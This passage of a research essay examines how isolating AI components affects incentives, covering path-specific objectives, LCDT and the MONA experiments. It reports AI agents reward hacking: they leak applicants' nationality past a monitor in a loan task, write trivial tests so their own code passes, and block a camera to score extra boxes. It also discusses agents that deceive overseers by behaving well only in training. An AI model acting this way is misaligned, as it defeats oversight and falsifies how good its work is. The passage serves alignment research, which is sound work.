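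The published scores don't clearly show how large the benefit is. On DROID, a public set of real-world robot tasks, the isolated model scored 0.55 and π0, the company's earlier jointly trained model, scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. The two models also had different training objectives. The isolated model set a record of 96.0% success on one group of simulated tasks, but reached only 85.8% on a group of long tasks where a competing model reached 94.5%. In its own real-world tests, the team ran each model only ten times per task.

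π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar performance at clearing a table. This advantage probably comes mostly from learning to predict movement tokens, since an older model that trained only on such tokens learned just as quickly. The extra objective added about 20% to the computation for training, which the faster learning more than repaid.

Isolation improved capability in these experiments, and they are good evidence that it can preserve earlier learning. They do not test whether isolation prevents one component from learning to steer another, because both components learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, which left no reward for distant results to pass upstream.

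### When two skills share parameters

Updates can also conflict within a language model that does two jobs. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions by reasoning in text and writing search queries. The usual method, represented here by Search-R1, trains one set of parameters for both skills. Li and colleagues froze the original model and added two *adapters*, small sets of trainable parameters. One was trained only on reasoning tokens and the other only on search tokens.

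They compared the methods on seven question-answering tests, using two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures are average shares of exactly correct answers:

| Training method | Instruction-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| One shared set of parameters | 33.6% | 30.3% |
| Several adapters that share gradients | 36.2% | 32.5% |
| Separate adapters for reasoning and search | 39.9% | 40.5% |

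A single adapter with as many parameters as the two together did about as well as the shared method, so extra capacity does not explain the gain. Two completely separate models did only slightly better than the two adapters.

Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to the gradients from reasoning and search tokens, which were nearly at right angles. This explanation is weaker than the results, because when two gradients are at right angles, a small step along one leaves the other loss almost unchanged. The angle shows that the two skills need different changes to the model, but not that one change undoes the other.

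The method also isolates the adapters only partially. Both adapters learn from the same reward for the final answer, so the reasoning adapter still gets credit for the searches and text that follow. In the terms used for the earlier experiments on reasoning text, separate adapters address the leak through shared parameters but not the leak through later text.

Another comparison by Li and colleagues comes closer to measuring what a component loses when it learns alone. They trained each specialist model on gradients from only one kind of token. They then had each specialist write its own kind of token while the untrained model wrote the other kind, and tested each adapter in the same way. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the search specialist scored 24.8% and the search adapter 37.2%. The difference for reasoning was small, with the specialist at 43.5% and the adapter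 at 44.8%.

Li and colleagues take this as further evidence that shared parameters cause harm. But each specialist was trained on one skill alone, while the adapters were trained together. The result may show that a component learns to search better when its partner is improving too, which would be a disadvantage of training components one at a time. Training the specialists also changed the whole model, while training the adapters did not, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

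Separate training has also helped where the jobs come from different fields. In *ACE-Brain-0*, Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on spatial reasoning, then trained separate copies of it for driving and for drones, and merged the copies into one model. They report better results than from training on all the data together or on one field after another. However, none of these copies used another's output, so there was no downstream result to keep out of a copy's training. The gain supports separating tasks whose updates conflict, but it isn't evidence about the drawbacks of isolating the steps of a single task.

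### Should AI services learn through one another?

Drexler's picture of advanced AI as a collection of services leaves open how developers should train those services. Suppose that the language service shared by the translator and the keyboard corrector in the earlier example gives them an internal representation of the text. The developers could train the language service alone and then freeze it, or they could send the translator's and corrector's errors back to it during training, so that it learns to provide a representation that helps them both.

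The argument for sending errors back is that it is more efficient. The translator's errors show which distinctions in the text matter for translation, which a general objective may not reveal. Without this information, each downstream service has to make up for what the representation lacks, as far as it can. The argument gets stronger as the local objective becomes a worse match for the downstream need, as the Warcraft maps and the AgentFlow planner suggest. Companies also face competitive pressure, since one that refuses to train its services through one another may sell a less capable product.

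The argument against letting errors flow back is that it makes the representation, which becomes more specialised to the services that use it, harder for people to interpret. The services also become more dependent on one another, so a collection of bounded services starts to behave like one large system. For example, if the developers replace the translator, they may have to retrain the language service, which also changes the input to the keyboard corrector.

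People on both sides of this argument can accept that isolation is a matter of degree, since a developer can train some services through one another and isolate others. The main drawback of training services through one another is opacity, which matters more for a service that plans actions than for one that corrects spelling.

One proposed compromise is to use *globally aligned* local rewards, where each component has its own reward, but that reward is kept in agreement with the system's final result. *Optimas* (2025) is a framework that does this for systems combining language models, tools and other components. Developers can then improve one component at a time, even if no gradient can pass through the others. *Optimas* reports better results than strong alternatives on five real-world tasks.

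A local reward that agrees with the total reward is attractive for efficiency, but it gives up the isolation. In the example of the awkward fact, including the fact makes the summary more accurate, but omitting it raises the total reward. Such a local reward would therefore train the summariser to omit the fact, even though the training software would compute the reward from the summary alone. Whether an objective is local in the sense that matters for myopia depends on what determined its values as well as on its inputs.

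Researchers have often measured how joint training changes performance, and the results favour joint training in some systems and isolation in others. But in the experiments above, they did not measure whether people could still understand what passed between the components, so the argument from opacity rests mainly on small examples, such as the item worth 2.5 that a decision-focused model can safely value at 0.5.

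A developer can narrow the disagreement by asking whether the downstream component's needs can be stated. The newspaper shop needed a different quantile, and the robot's action expert needed features that predict movement. In both cases, a better local objective could meet the need without a gradient from downstream. If no one can state the need, the developer must choose between a less capable system and one whose interface may change in meaning during training.

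Using text at the interface makes this choice somewhat easier. People can read a summary more easily than a list of activations and can notice if it starts to contain strange abbreviations, but they cannot tell from the summary alone whether it leaves out an awkward fact.

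## What can it mean to hold downstream components fixed when scoring an output?

In counterfactual scoring, holding a downstream component "fixed" can mean two different things, and only one of them isolates the upstream component.

A developer might freeze the drafting model's *parameters*. The drafting model still replies to each new summary, and the summariser's score depends on that reply. Alternatively, the developer might fix the drafting model's *response*. The summariser's score then depends on the reply the drafting model would have written to some default summary, whatever the summariser actually wrote.

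### Solving the example both ways

If the developer freezes B's parameters in the earlier example with components A and B, again with k = 2, A's score is the total loss, (t − 1)² + (2t − 4)². Its slope, 2(t − 1) + 4(2t − 4), is zero at t = 1.8. Joint training gave the same result because B had already reached its cap. Even with B frozen, A can still lower the task loss by changing what B receives.

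To hold B's response fixed, the developer picks a default output t̄ and scores A as though B had received t̄. A's score is then (t − 1)² + (2t̄ − 4)². The last term is 4 if t̄ = 1 and 16 if t̄ = 0, but A cannot change it, so A settles at t = 1. The default is used only for scoring, and B still receives A's real output when the system runs.

This also works for text, where a stop-gradient has no effect, because the developer changes only the reward. In the example of the awkward fact, suppose that customers see the reply but not the summary:

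| How the developer scores the summariser | Summary with the fact | Summary without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting model frozen but responding | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 |
| Reply fixed, default summary includes the fact | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Reply fixed, default summary omits the fact | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 |

Training favours omitting the fact when the downstream component's parameters are frozen. If its reply is fixed instead, training favours including the fact by 0.2 points, whichever default the developer chose.

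### Reading control incentives from a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows which parts of a decision problem affect which others. Some nodes stand for an agent's decisions, some for the quantities that make up its score, and the rest for other relevant factors. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. In the customer-service system, arrows run from the letter to the summary, from the summary to the reply, and from the reply to the customer's satisfaction.

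Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used such diagrams to give control incentives an exact definition. Let the agent make its best decision. Now suppose that a variable X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else still followed from the actual decision. The agent has a control incentive over X if this swap would change its expected score:

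E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

U is the agent's score and E is the average over chance events. If the agent has several equally good ways of deciding, the condition must hold for all of them. The left side is a *nested counterfactual*, because it puts the result of one hypothetical decision inside a world where the agent decided differently.

We can check this in the example. Under joint training, A's best output is t = 1.8, with a total loss of 0.8. If t stayed at 1.8 but b took the value it would have had under t = 1, the total loss would be 0.64 + 4 = 4.64. The swap changes the score, so A has a control incentive over b. If A is scored only on its local loss, changing b doesn't affect the score, so A has no such incentive.

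Developers rarely know all the numbers in a diagram, but they can often draw its arrows. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the score. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value under every decision, so the swap does nothing. If no path leads from X to the score, the swap changes X but not the score. Conversely, for any diagram with a path from the decision through X to the score, they showed how to choose numbers that produce the incentive.

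A control incentive therefore requires a path, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. The criterion cannot measure how strong an incentive is, and its results are only right if the diagram's arrows are. *MONA* (2025) uses it to prove that an agent trained step by step can have control incentives over the current step's state and rewards, but not over those of later steps.

This definition is narrower than the "intervention incentive" that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2019, which covered any variable that an agent would benefit from setting. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) pointed out that this included things the agent could not bring about. A summariser might score better if the customer had written a happier letter, but the summary can't change a letter that the customer has already sent.

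The path criterion does not distinguish honest influence from manipulation, which matters for components that are supposed to influence one another. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers an agent whose conduct a person observes before making a decision. Honest conduct and manipulation both affect the decision through what the person observes, and both routes satisfy the criterion. Separating them requires identifying which particular path carries the benefit.

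### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this question about paths into a training objective in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They were concerned with parts of the world they call *delicate*, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their approach removes any incentive for the agent to influence those beliefs, rather than trying to reward the right ones.

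They also mention that a developer may want to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. This reason applies directly to systems of components, where the drafting model's reply can be the protected variable even if the developer could write a good reward for it.

Call the protected variable Z, the agent's action a, and a default action ā. The objective measures how much the score changes when the agent takes a instead of ā, but lets that change spread only along the arrows that the developer has kept. Leaving out the other arrows gives:

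```
ordinary score of a       =  U(a, Z under a)
path-specific score of a  =  U(a, Z under ā)
```

In the paper's notation, the second line is U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε), where π is the policy the agent expects to follow later and ε stands for chance events. The full definition also subtracts the score of the default action, which is the same for every a and so cannot change which action is best. For component A, U is the total loss and Z is B's output, so the formula gives (t − 1)² + (2t̄ − 4)², as before.

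The proof that this removes the control incentive builds on the path criterion. Farquhar and colleagues delete every arrow that leads from the action to Z, including routes through other parts of the world. If the summariser could also write a note in the customer's file, and the drafting model read that file, the developer would have to delete that route too. The reduced diagram has no directed path from the action through Z to the score, so it allows no control incentive over Z. They then show that maximising the path-specific score in the real world is equivalent to maximising the ordinary score in a modified world, where everything that depends on Z receives the value Z would have had under ā, so the agent has the incentives of the reduced diagram.

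*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects the same criterion to intention. It proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome, in a formal sense, only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its score. The protected variable can also be an instruction to shut down. Under an older proposal called causal indifference, an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction without trying to make it more or less likely. According to *Human Control* (2023), this is a special case of a path-specific objective.

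### Choosing the default

The choice of default made no difference in the examples so far, because the upstream output affected the final result only through B. Now suppose the final result also depends directly on t, so the task loss is (t + b − 4)², where b = 2t is B's output.

| How the developer scores A | A's output t |
|---|---|
| Local loss only | 1 |
| B frozen but responding | 1.3 |
| B's response fixed, default t̄ = 1 | 1.5 |
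| B's response fixed, default t̄ = 0 | 2.5 |

A path-specific objective removes A's incentive to work through B, but still rewards A for its direct effect on the result. How far this moves A from its own task depends on the default t̄. With t̄ = 0, A is scored as if B contributed nothing, so A learns to make up the difference itself and moves further from its own task than it would under joint training. A developer who wants a fully myopic component must also remove the direct path, leaving only the local objective.

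Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default value of Z. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy the developer trusts, such as a simple program that copies the most important sentences from each letter. If that's not possible, the developer can use a rule for how Z tends to change without interference, or hold Z at its current value. The default must not depend on the action being scored, even indirectly, because that would restore the incentive. It also should not depend on the agent's current policy, because then the usual guarantees that training will converge no longer apply.

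An agent trained this way can still respond to changes in the protected variable. In a toy problem, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point. A short route earns 10 but is blocked by a person, whom the agent can push into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and collects 10. When the score holds the person's position fixed, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. But if this agent acts at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short route. It averages 1.43 points, compared with 1 when it never acts at random.

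### The content-recommendation experiment

Everitt and colleagues had already illustrated control incentives with a recommendation system. A system rewarded for the number of clicks may benefit from changing users' opinions so that their clicks become easier to predict. They suggested rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of each user's original preferences. The system would still have an incentive to find suitable content, but not to change what users like.

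Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives on this problem, using a simulation from a study by David Krueger and colleagues. A population of small neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often. All users also became slightly more interested in whatever the networks showed them.

Gradient descent trained the networks to predict clicks. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and every ten steps a selection procedure copied the best-scoring networks over the worst. This selection created an incentive to influence users, because networks whose users had become loyal and predictable scored higher.

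The researchers protected the users' preferences but not their loyalty, since they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty through good service. They then tried three versions of the score used for selection. The first calculated the score as though users still had their original preferences. The second used the preferences users would have developed after random recommendations. The third assumed that each user came to like their favourite type of article slightly more at every step.

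On average over 100 runs, all three versions reduced drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary selection. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

These results show that removing one path from the score can reduce one kind of influence with little downside. But the simulation stores preferences as a table of numbers, which the researchers could read and replace exactly. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how well it would work if developers had to estimate the protected variable.

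Preferences also kept drifting. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because users always became more interested in what they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, since they showed users the same kinds of article more often. This drift occurred without any incentive to cause it, so removing the incentive could not prevent it.

### What path-specific objectives cannot guarantee

That drift is a side effect. An agent with no control incentive over a variable may still change it systematically while pursuing something else. If a developer rewards short summaries, the summariser may start leaving out dates, which makes the replies vaguer even though it isn't rewarded for vague replies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues for a broader definition of incentives to influence, because such cases count as accidents under the usual one.

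Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the protected variable to be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling. A single harmful example can show that a variable is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that one is stable. They think it may be reasonable to assume that political beliefs are stable, since these already withstand influence from many directions. But if the content that interests a person most also radicalises them, an agent could cause harm just by recommending interesting content. A drafting model that changes its advice whenever a summary uses a different synonym would also be unstable.

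The path-specific score is also hard to measure, because experiments alone cannot in general determine it for effects that take more than one step. Suppose a summary changes a customer's mood, which affects both the customer's next letter and the drafting model's next reply. If the developer wants to count the effect on the letter but hold the reply at its default, the score depends on the actual mood for the letter and the default mood for the reply. No experiment can put the same customer in both moods at once. The developer can instead use a simulation, or make extra assumptions about how the variables are related.

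Part of this is easier when the downstream component is software, because a developer can run copies of a frozen drafting model on the actual summary and the default summary, then compare the replies. Effects that pass through customers are still hard to compare because customers can't be copied. The developer also has to know which arrows belong in the causal diagram and decide which variables to protect.

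### Difference rewards give credit for the whole team's result

Researchers who train teams of agents use a similar comparison for the opposite purpose. If several agents share one reward, each agent learns slowly, because the reward also depends on everything the others do. A *difference reward* reduces this noise by comparing the team's actual reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action:

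difference reward = team reward − team reward with this agent's default action

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent actually did, so any action that raises its difference reward also raises the team's reward. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a reward with this property *factored*. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* explains that the subtraction removes some of the noise from other agents' activity and leaves the effect of the agent's own choices.

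A difference reward does not make the summariser myopic. Suppose the default action is to include the awkward fact, which gives a team reward of 1.4. Omitting the fact gives 1.7, so the summariser's difference reward is 0.3 for omitting the fact and 0 for including it. Training still favours omission, with less noise than before.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, developed a version called COMA that needs no default action. During training, a separate network called a critic estimates Q, the team's expected future reward for any combination of actions. An agent's credit is Q for the actions that the team took, minus the average of Q over the actions this agent might have taken:

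credit = Q(a, others) − Σ π(a′) × Q(a′, others)

Here a is the agent's actual action, a′ runs over its possible actions, and π(a′) is the probability of a′. The other agents' present actions stay fixed, but Q includes everything that follows from the agents' actions, so an agent still gets credit for distant results. Foerster and colleagues proved that subtracting the average as a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, so COMA trains the agents towards the same team result as a shared reward does.

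COMA was tested on small battles in the computer game StarCraft, where each unit was a separate agent with a limited view. In four scenarios, it raised the average win rate by 4 to 10 percentage points compared with a method that used the same kind of critic and an ordinary baseline. This is evidence that COMA assigns credit more accurately, which helps agents coordinate but does not help isolate them.

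### When the comparison isolates a component by accident

In COMA's setting, all agents act at once, so one agent's action cannot affect what the others do in that step. This matters because, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, a baseline leaves the expected update unbiased only if it doesn't depend on the agent's action. But in a pipeline, the drafting model's reply depends on the summary, so keeping the actual reply in the baseline would change what the summariser learns.

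*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for teams that act in sequence. Its baseline holds only the upstream outputs fixed and lets downstream agents respond to each alternative. If the team reward is a sum of separate contributions, the resulting credit consists of a *direct effect*, which is the change in the agent's own contribution, and an *indirect effect*, which is the change it causes in the contributions of downstream agents.

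The awkward fact shows how different these can be. Suppose the summariser includes or omits it with equal probability:

| Credit for the summariser | Summary with the fact | Summary without it | Average update towards omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, on accuracy | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Indirect effect, through the reply | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Total | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.075 |

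The total update is the same as with a shared reward. But if a developer applied COMA's formula unchanged, keeping the actual reply fixed while averaging over summaries, the summariser's update would reflect only the direct effect. It would be −0.05, the same as if the developer had trained the summariser on accuracy alone.

Deshmukh and colleagues treat the missing indirect effect as a defect because they want a better team result. Their method, which includes it, reduced regret during training by 17 percent on science questions compared with the best similar method, and by 61 percent on Python programming compared with giving every agent the same credit. A developer who wanted isolation could instead calculate both effects and discard the indirect one. This would work only as well as the reward was divided into separate contributions. If accuracy and satisfaction interact, the direct effect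 may still contain some of the drafting model's influence.

### LCDT puts the cut in the agent's own reasoning

The methods so far change the score that trains a component. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a forum post, instead describes how an agent could reason so that it never tries to influence other agents. It starts from causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected effects according to a causal model. An LCDT ("lonely" causal decision theory) agent first removes the last arrow on every path in the model from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions. It then chooses the best action in the altered model.

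To fill the gap, the agent assumes that others will respond to its typical behaviour. In the example, suppose the summariser expects to omit the fact half the time. Whatever it writes, it then expects satisfaction of 0.65, the average of 0.4 and 0.9. Including the fact scores 1.65 and omitting it 1.45, so it includes the fact. This is much like a path-specific objective with every other agent's decision protected.

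LCDT is meant to prevent deception, which usually involves changing what somebody else will do. In one of the post's test problems, an agent doesn't know whether it is still in training, where misbehaving earns 1 point and ends the run, or already in use, where misbehaving earns 4 points. A patient agent might behave well until it was likely to be in use. An LCDT agent cannot expect good behaviour to influence its overseer, so it misbehaves at once and the developers can see the problem.

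The same cut makes the agent much less useful. It would have no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it would not expect the request to have any effect. If a person rated its summaries, it would have no preference among them. The post therefore proposes using LCDT mainly for simulation, where an agent only has to predict what another system would do and copy it. The post's preferred system to simulate is an idealised version of a person who can consult many copies of themselves.

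### Objections to LCDT

In the discussion, Joe Collman argued that the altered model contradicts itself. If an LCDT agent burns somebody's kite, it knows that the kite is gone but must still expect the owner to fly it as often as before. Nearly every action changes what other people can do, so the agent must either believe that its actions achieve nothing or accept contradictions like this. Evan Hubinger accepted the contradictions. He replied that the agent can learn from an accurate model, since the cuts apply only when it makes a decision, and that the cuts should do no harm when its task is to simulate something.

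Another commenter pointed out that a causal model with cut arrows will still calculate a score for every action. The score may be strange, though, and an agent that relies on it could do something ineffective or dangerous.

Collman also worried about harm to others, since an LCDT agent would accept any damage for a tiny gain elsewhere if that damage affected its score only through other agents. For example, it might delete itself to free some disk space. Hubinger answered that LCDT is meant to prevent deception and does not by itself make an agent's goals good. He said that an agent that is going to delete itself will do so during training, where developers can notice and correct it.

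This answer is less convincing in another of Collman's examples. An agent that cannot expect to influence which of two buttons a person presses could still rewire the buttons to swap what they do. One reply was that the agent would have no reason to hide the wiring. Collman agreed, but said that repeated correction would remove only the tricks people noticed. A path-specific objective that protected only the person's choice would still allow the agent to swap the buttons, because the rewiring changes the result without changing the choice.

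LCDT also has to recognise agents. If its model represents a person as many small mechanisms and labels none of them as an agent, it will cut no causal links and may deceive that person as readily as any other system would. The post suggests that a learned model might naturally contain the concept of an agent, or that developers could train it to apply the label as broadly as people do. In a pipeline, the developer can at least label the other components directly, but would still have to label the customers.

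The same problem can arise inside an agent that simulates a person. An accurate simulation may itself count as an agent, and LCDT would then prevent the system from judging how changes to the simulation affect the result. Hubinger called this a real concern and said it might be impossible to simulate an agent efficiently without creating one internally.

One commenter thought "myopia" was the wrong word, because an LCDT agent can still make long-term plans as long as their benefits don't depend on influencing another agent. It might start building a factory today if it already expected to continue the work tomorrow. The reply suggested "selective myopia" or "agent myopia" instead. LCDT is closer to being blind to consequences that pass through other agents than to placing no value on the future. The post considers building LCDT on top of a learned model of the world but reports no experiments,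 so it is unknown whether training could produce an agent that reliably reasons this way.

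## Does scoring a component through a frozen partner keep it from steering that partner?

A frozen partner still responds to what it receives, so scoring a component by that response rewards the component for steering the partner. Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Sebastian Farquhar and Rohin Shah, demonstrated this in *MONA*. They trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and scored each rewrite by a frozen model's decision after reading it. The rewriting model learned to let nationality influence those decisions anyway. When the researchers instead scored the rewrites on their own merits, this influence did not appear.

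### The training objective

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is meant to reduce *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. In a *single-step* hack, one bad action is enough, as when a chatbot flatters a user. A *multi-step* hack takes two or more actions that earn the reward only in combination. For example, a summariser contributes to a multi-step hack when it omits an awkward fact so that the next component can write a more pleasing reply.

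Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on everything that follows from it. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

```
ordinary training  =  reward now + expected sum of all later rewards
MONA               =  reward now + overseer's approval of the action
```

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and it replaces the downstream reward in the upstream component's training. The component can therefore still learn to prepare for later steps, as long as the overseer can see why the preparation is useful. The developer splits each recorded run into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and applies the usual policy-gradient update to each step separately.

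The theorem in *MONA* rules out control incentives only over later states and rewards. The agent's action still affects its score through the overseer's approval, so the agent can gain by misleading the overseer about that action. The theorem also assumes that later events don't affect the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before approving, control incentives over later events become possible again.

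The researchers also proved that MONA can do better than imitation. Suppose the approval equals the reward that an expert would collect after the agent's action. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, so it does at least as well as the expert from every starting point. If the approval instead assumes that an optimal policy takes over, the agent's own policy is also optimal.

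"Best" here means best by the measured reward, however. If that reward is faulty, the best policy may be a hack, and an agent trained on a perfect forecast of that policy's rewards would learn the hack one step at a time. The approval helps with safety only if it reflects what people want more accurately than the measured reward does.

### A loan decision in two steps

In the loan task, the agent first rewrites an application as a list of relevant factors, without the applicant's nationality. It then reads only this list and accepts or rejects the application. The same model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, performs both steps, so the upstream and downstream components share parameters.

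The researchers generated the applications by computer. They marked an application "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30% of these answers. They made applicants Welsh if the final answer was "accept" and English if it was "reject". The final answers count as correct, so cash flow agrees with the right answer 70% of the time and nationality agrees with it 100% of the time.

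A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so a higher average shows that nationality influenced the decision. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash set the reward for the rewrite. It read everything the agent wrote and deducted up to 1 point for references to nationality.

To test whether nationality caused the decisions, the researchers swapped it in each application and left everything else unchanged, including the right answer. The swap should not affect the reward of an agent that ignores nationality. They trained five agents with each method, using different random seeds:

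| Measure | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward for the decision | Above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
| Penalty from the monitor | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of swapping nationality | Large fall in reward | Little change |

The ordinarily trained agents passed information about nationality across the interface while rarely triggering the monitor. MONA agents earned less measured reward but behaved as intended, making about the best decisions possible without using nationality.

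The monitor had very little effect. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded references to nationality, but the agents from ordinary training still concealed nationality. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning it before this training. Since there was almost nothing for the monitor to penalise, MONA probably gave the rewriting step very little to learn from. The experiment is therefore good evidence that withholding the decision's reward removes the unwanted influence, but much weaker evidence that approval can teach an upstream component to do useful work.

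### What happened when a frozen model made the decision

The researchers then used a frozen model to determine approval. It read the agent's rewrite and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the rewrite. The agents quickly learned to exploit the frozen model, and swapping nationality once again changed the decisions. This happened even though the rewriting step learned only from its own score and the deciding model never changed.

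Let q be the share of applications on which the frozen model decides correctly. The average score for the rewrites is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. If the rewrites convey only the applicants' finances, q can't exceed 0.7 and the average score can't exceed 0.4. Suppose the agent finds a way of writing that makes the frozen model's decisions depend partly on nationality, and q rises to 0.8. The average score then rises to 0.6, so training reinforces that way of writing.

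The researchers had fixed the downstream model's parameters, but its response still depended on the rewrite it received, as it must for the model to be useful. That dependence is enough for the rewriting component to steer it, even if the frozen model does nothing to help and does not represent nationality as relevant.

Freezing does prevent the two steps from adapting to each other. An appendix to *MONA* shows how much this contributes under ordinary training. The researchers gave the agent's rewrites to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its reward with the reward the agent earned by making its own decisions. In this test, the frozen model's decisions did not train the agent. They calculated a *learned decision advantage*:

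advantage = (agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward

Early in ordinary training, the advantage was low, meaning the frozen model could use the rewrites nearly as well as the agent could. The agent had learned to exploit how an untrained model already responds. The advantage rose later, when the agent found a better strategy. Its second step learned to recover the nationality information from the first step, which made the rewrites less effective with the frozen model.

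A high advantage alone does not show that the steps are coordinating harmfully. MONA agents had an advantage of about 50% because their second step had learned to make good decisions from neutral rewrites. Their reward was about 0.4, so the frozen model's was only about 0.2. The nationality swap is still needed to tell harmless skill from hidden influence.

These results suggest that freezing the customer-service system's drafting model would prevent it from developing a private code with the summariser, but would not stop the summariser from steering it. The evidence comes from one artificial task in which the forbidden variable was perfectly informative, so it does not show how often this steering would happen in practice.

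### When an agent writes its own tests

In the loan task, the designers wanted a lower measured reward because a fair decision-maker could earn at most 0.4. In a second task, the agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better work.

For each short programming problem, the agent first wrote ten test cases, then wrote code to pass them. A fixed language model scored the test cases for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code was scored by the share of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. An agent could therefore make the coding step easier by writing correct but trivial tests.

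Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They trained it ten times with each method and measured true performance using separate, high-quality tests.

After about 500 steps of ordinary training, agents often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For example, one agent was asked for a program that sorts a list and tested it only on a list that was already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed every test. Such agents earned a high measured reward but did badly on the separate tests. MONA agents earned less measured reward but wrote more varied tests and much better code.

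Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also trained the test-writing step. In the example of components A and B, isolation raised the total loss, which was assumed to measure what the developer wanted. Here, the measured reward was a poor guide to the code's quality, so preventing the agent from optimising it across both steps improved the result.

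MONA still allows single-step hacks in this task. In the second step, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem.

### How far ahead can an agent safely optimise?

To study longer plans, the researchers used a simulated agent on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the run ends when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The measured reward is 1 point per box, while the true score is +1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Ignoring a small penalty for each move, blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes gets a measured reward of 2 and a true score of 0, while the intended behaviour gets 1 on both.

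The researchers computed the approval from a policy that always behaved as intended. They then varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of steps over which the agent maximised its reward before relying on the approval. A one-step horizon is MONA, and a horizon covering the whole run is ordinary training.

With accurate approval, a one-step horizon produced the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made the hack more likely. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even when the approval was very noisy, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the hack. Removing the approval made the task harder to learn but led to less hacking than very noisy approval did.

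A longer horizon was safe when the hack took more steps. In one variant, the agent had to use up to three boxes to block the camera, so it could optimise further ahead without finding the hack. A developer who does not know what hacks are possible cannot calculate the longest safe horizon and has to choose a cautious one.

A longer horizon does not always increase the measured reward. The researchers constructed a small decision problem in which a one-step agent happens to take the best path and earns 91 points, while a two-step agent chooses a path that ends at −91. An agent with a short horizon can also reach the first stage of a hack by accident, if that stage pays well, and then learn to exploit it. The researchers think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for the whole hack, but the possibility prevents a general proof that a short horizon rules out longer hacks.

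They repeated the comparison between ordinary training and MONA with a neural network trained by PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the data they released:

| Training method | Hacking rate | Rate of intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| PPO with MONA and accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

To test whether the agent had avoided the hack only because it never tried it, the researchers took an agent that always hacked and trained it with MONA. It unlearned the hack about as quickly as a new agent learned the intended behaviour, so MONA had changed what training rewarded as well as what the agent explored.

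None of these tasks had two separate components that both kept learning, but the researchers also built one in which two learning agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but eventually returned to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Since ordinary training did not produce lasting collusion, the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

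### Six ways to form the approval

The frozen decision-maker failed as a source of approval because its judgement depended on an outcome that the agent could influence. *MONA* places it on a scale of six ways to form the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
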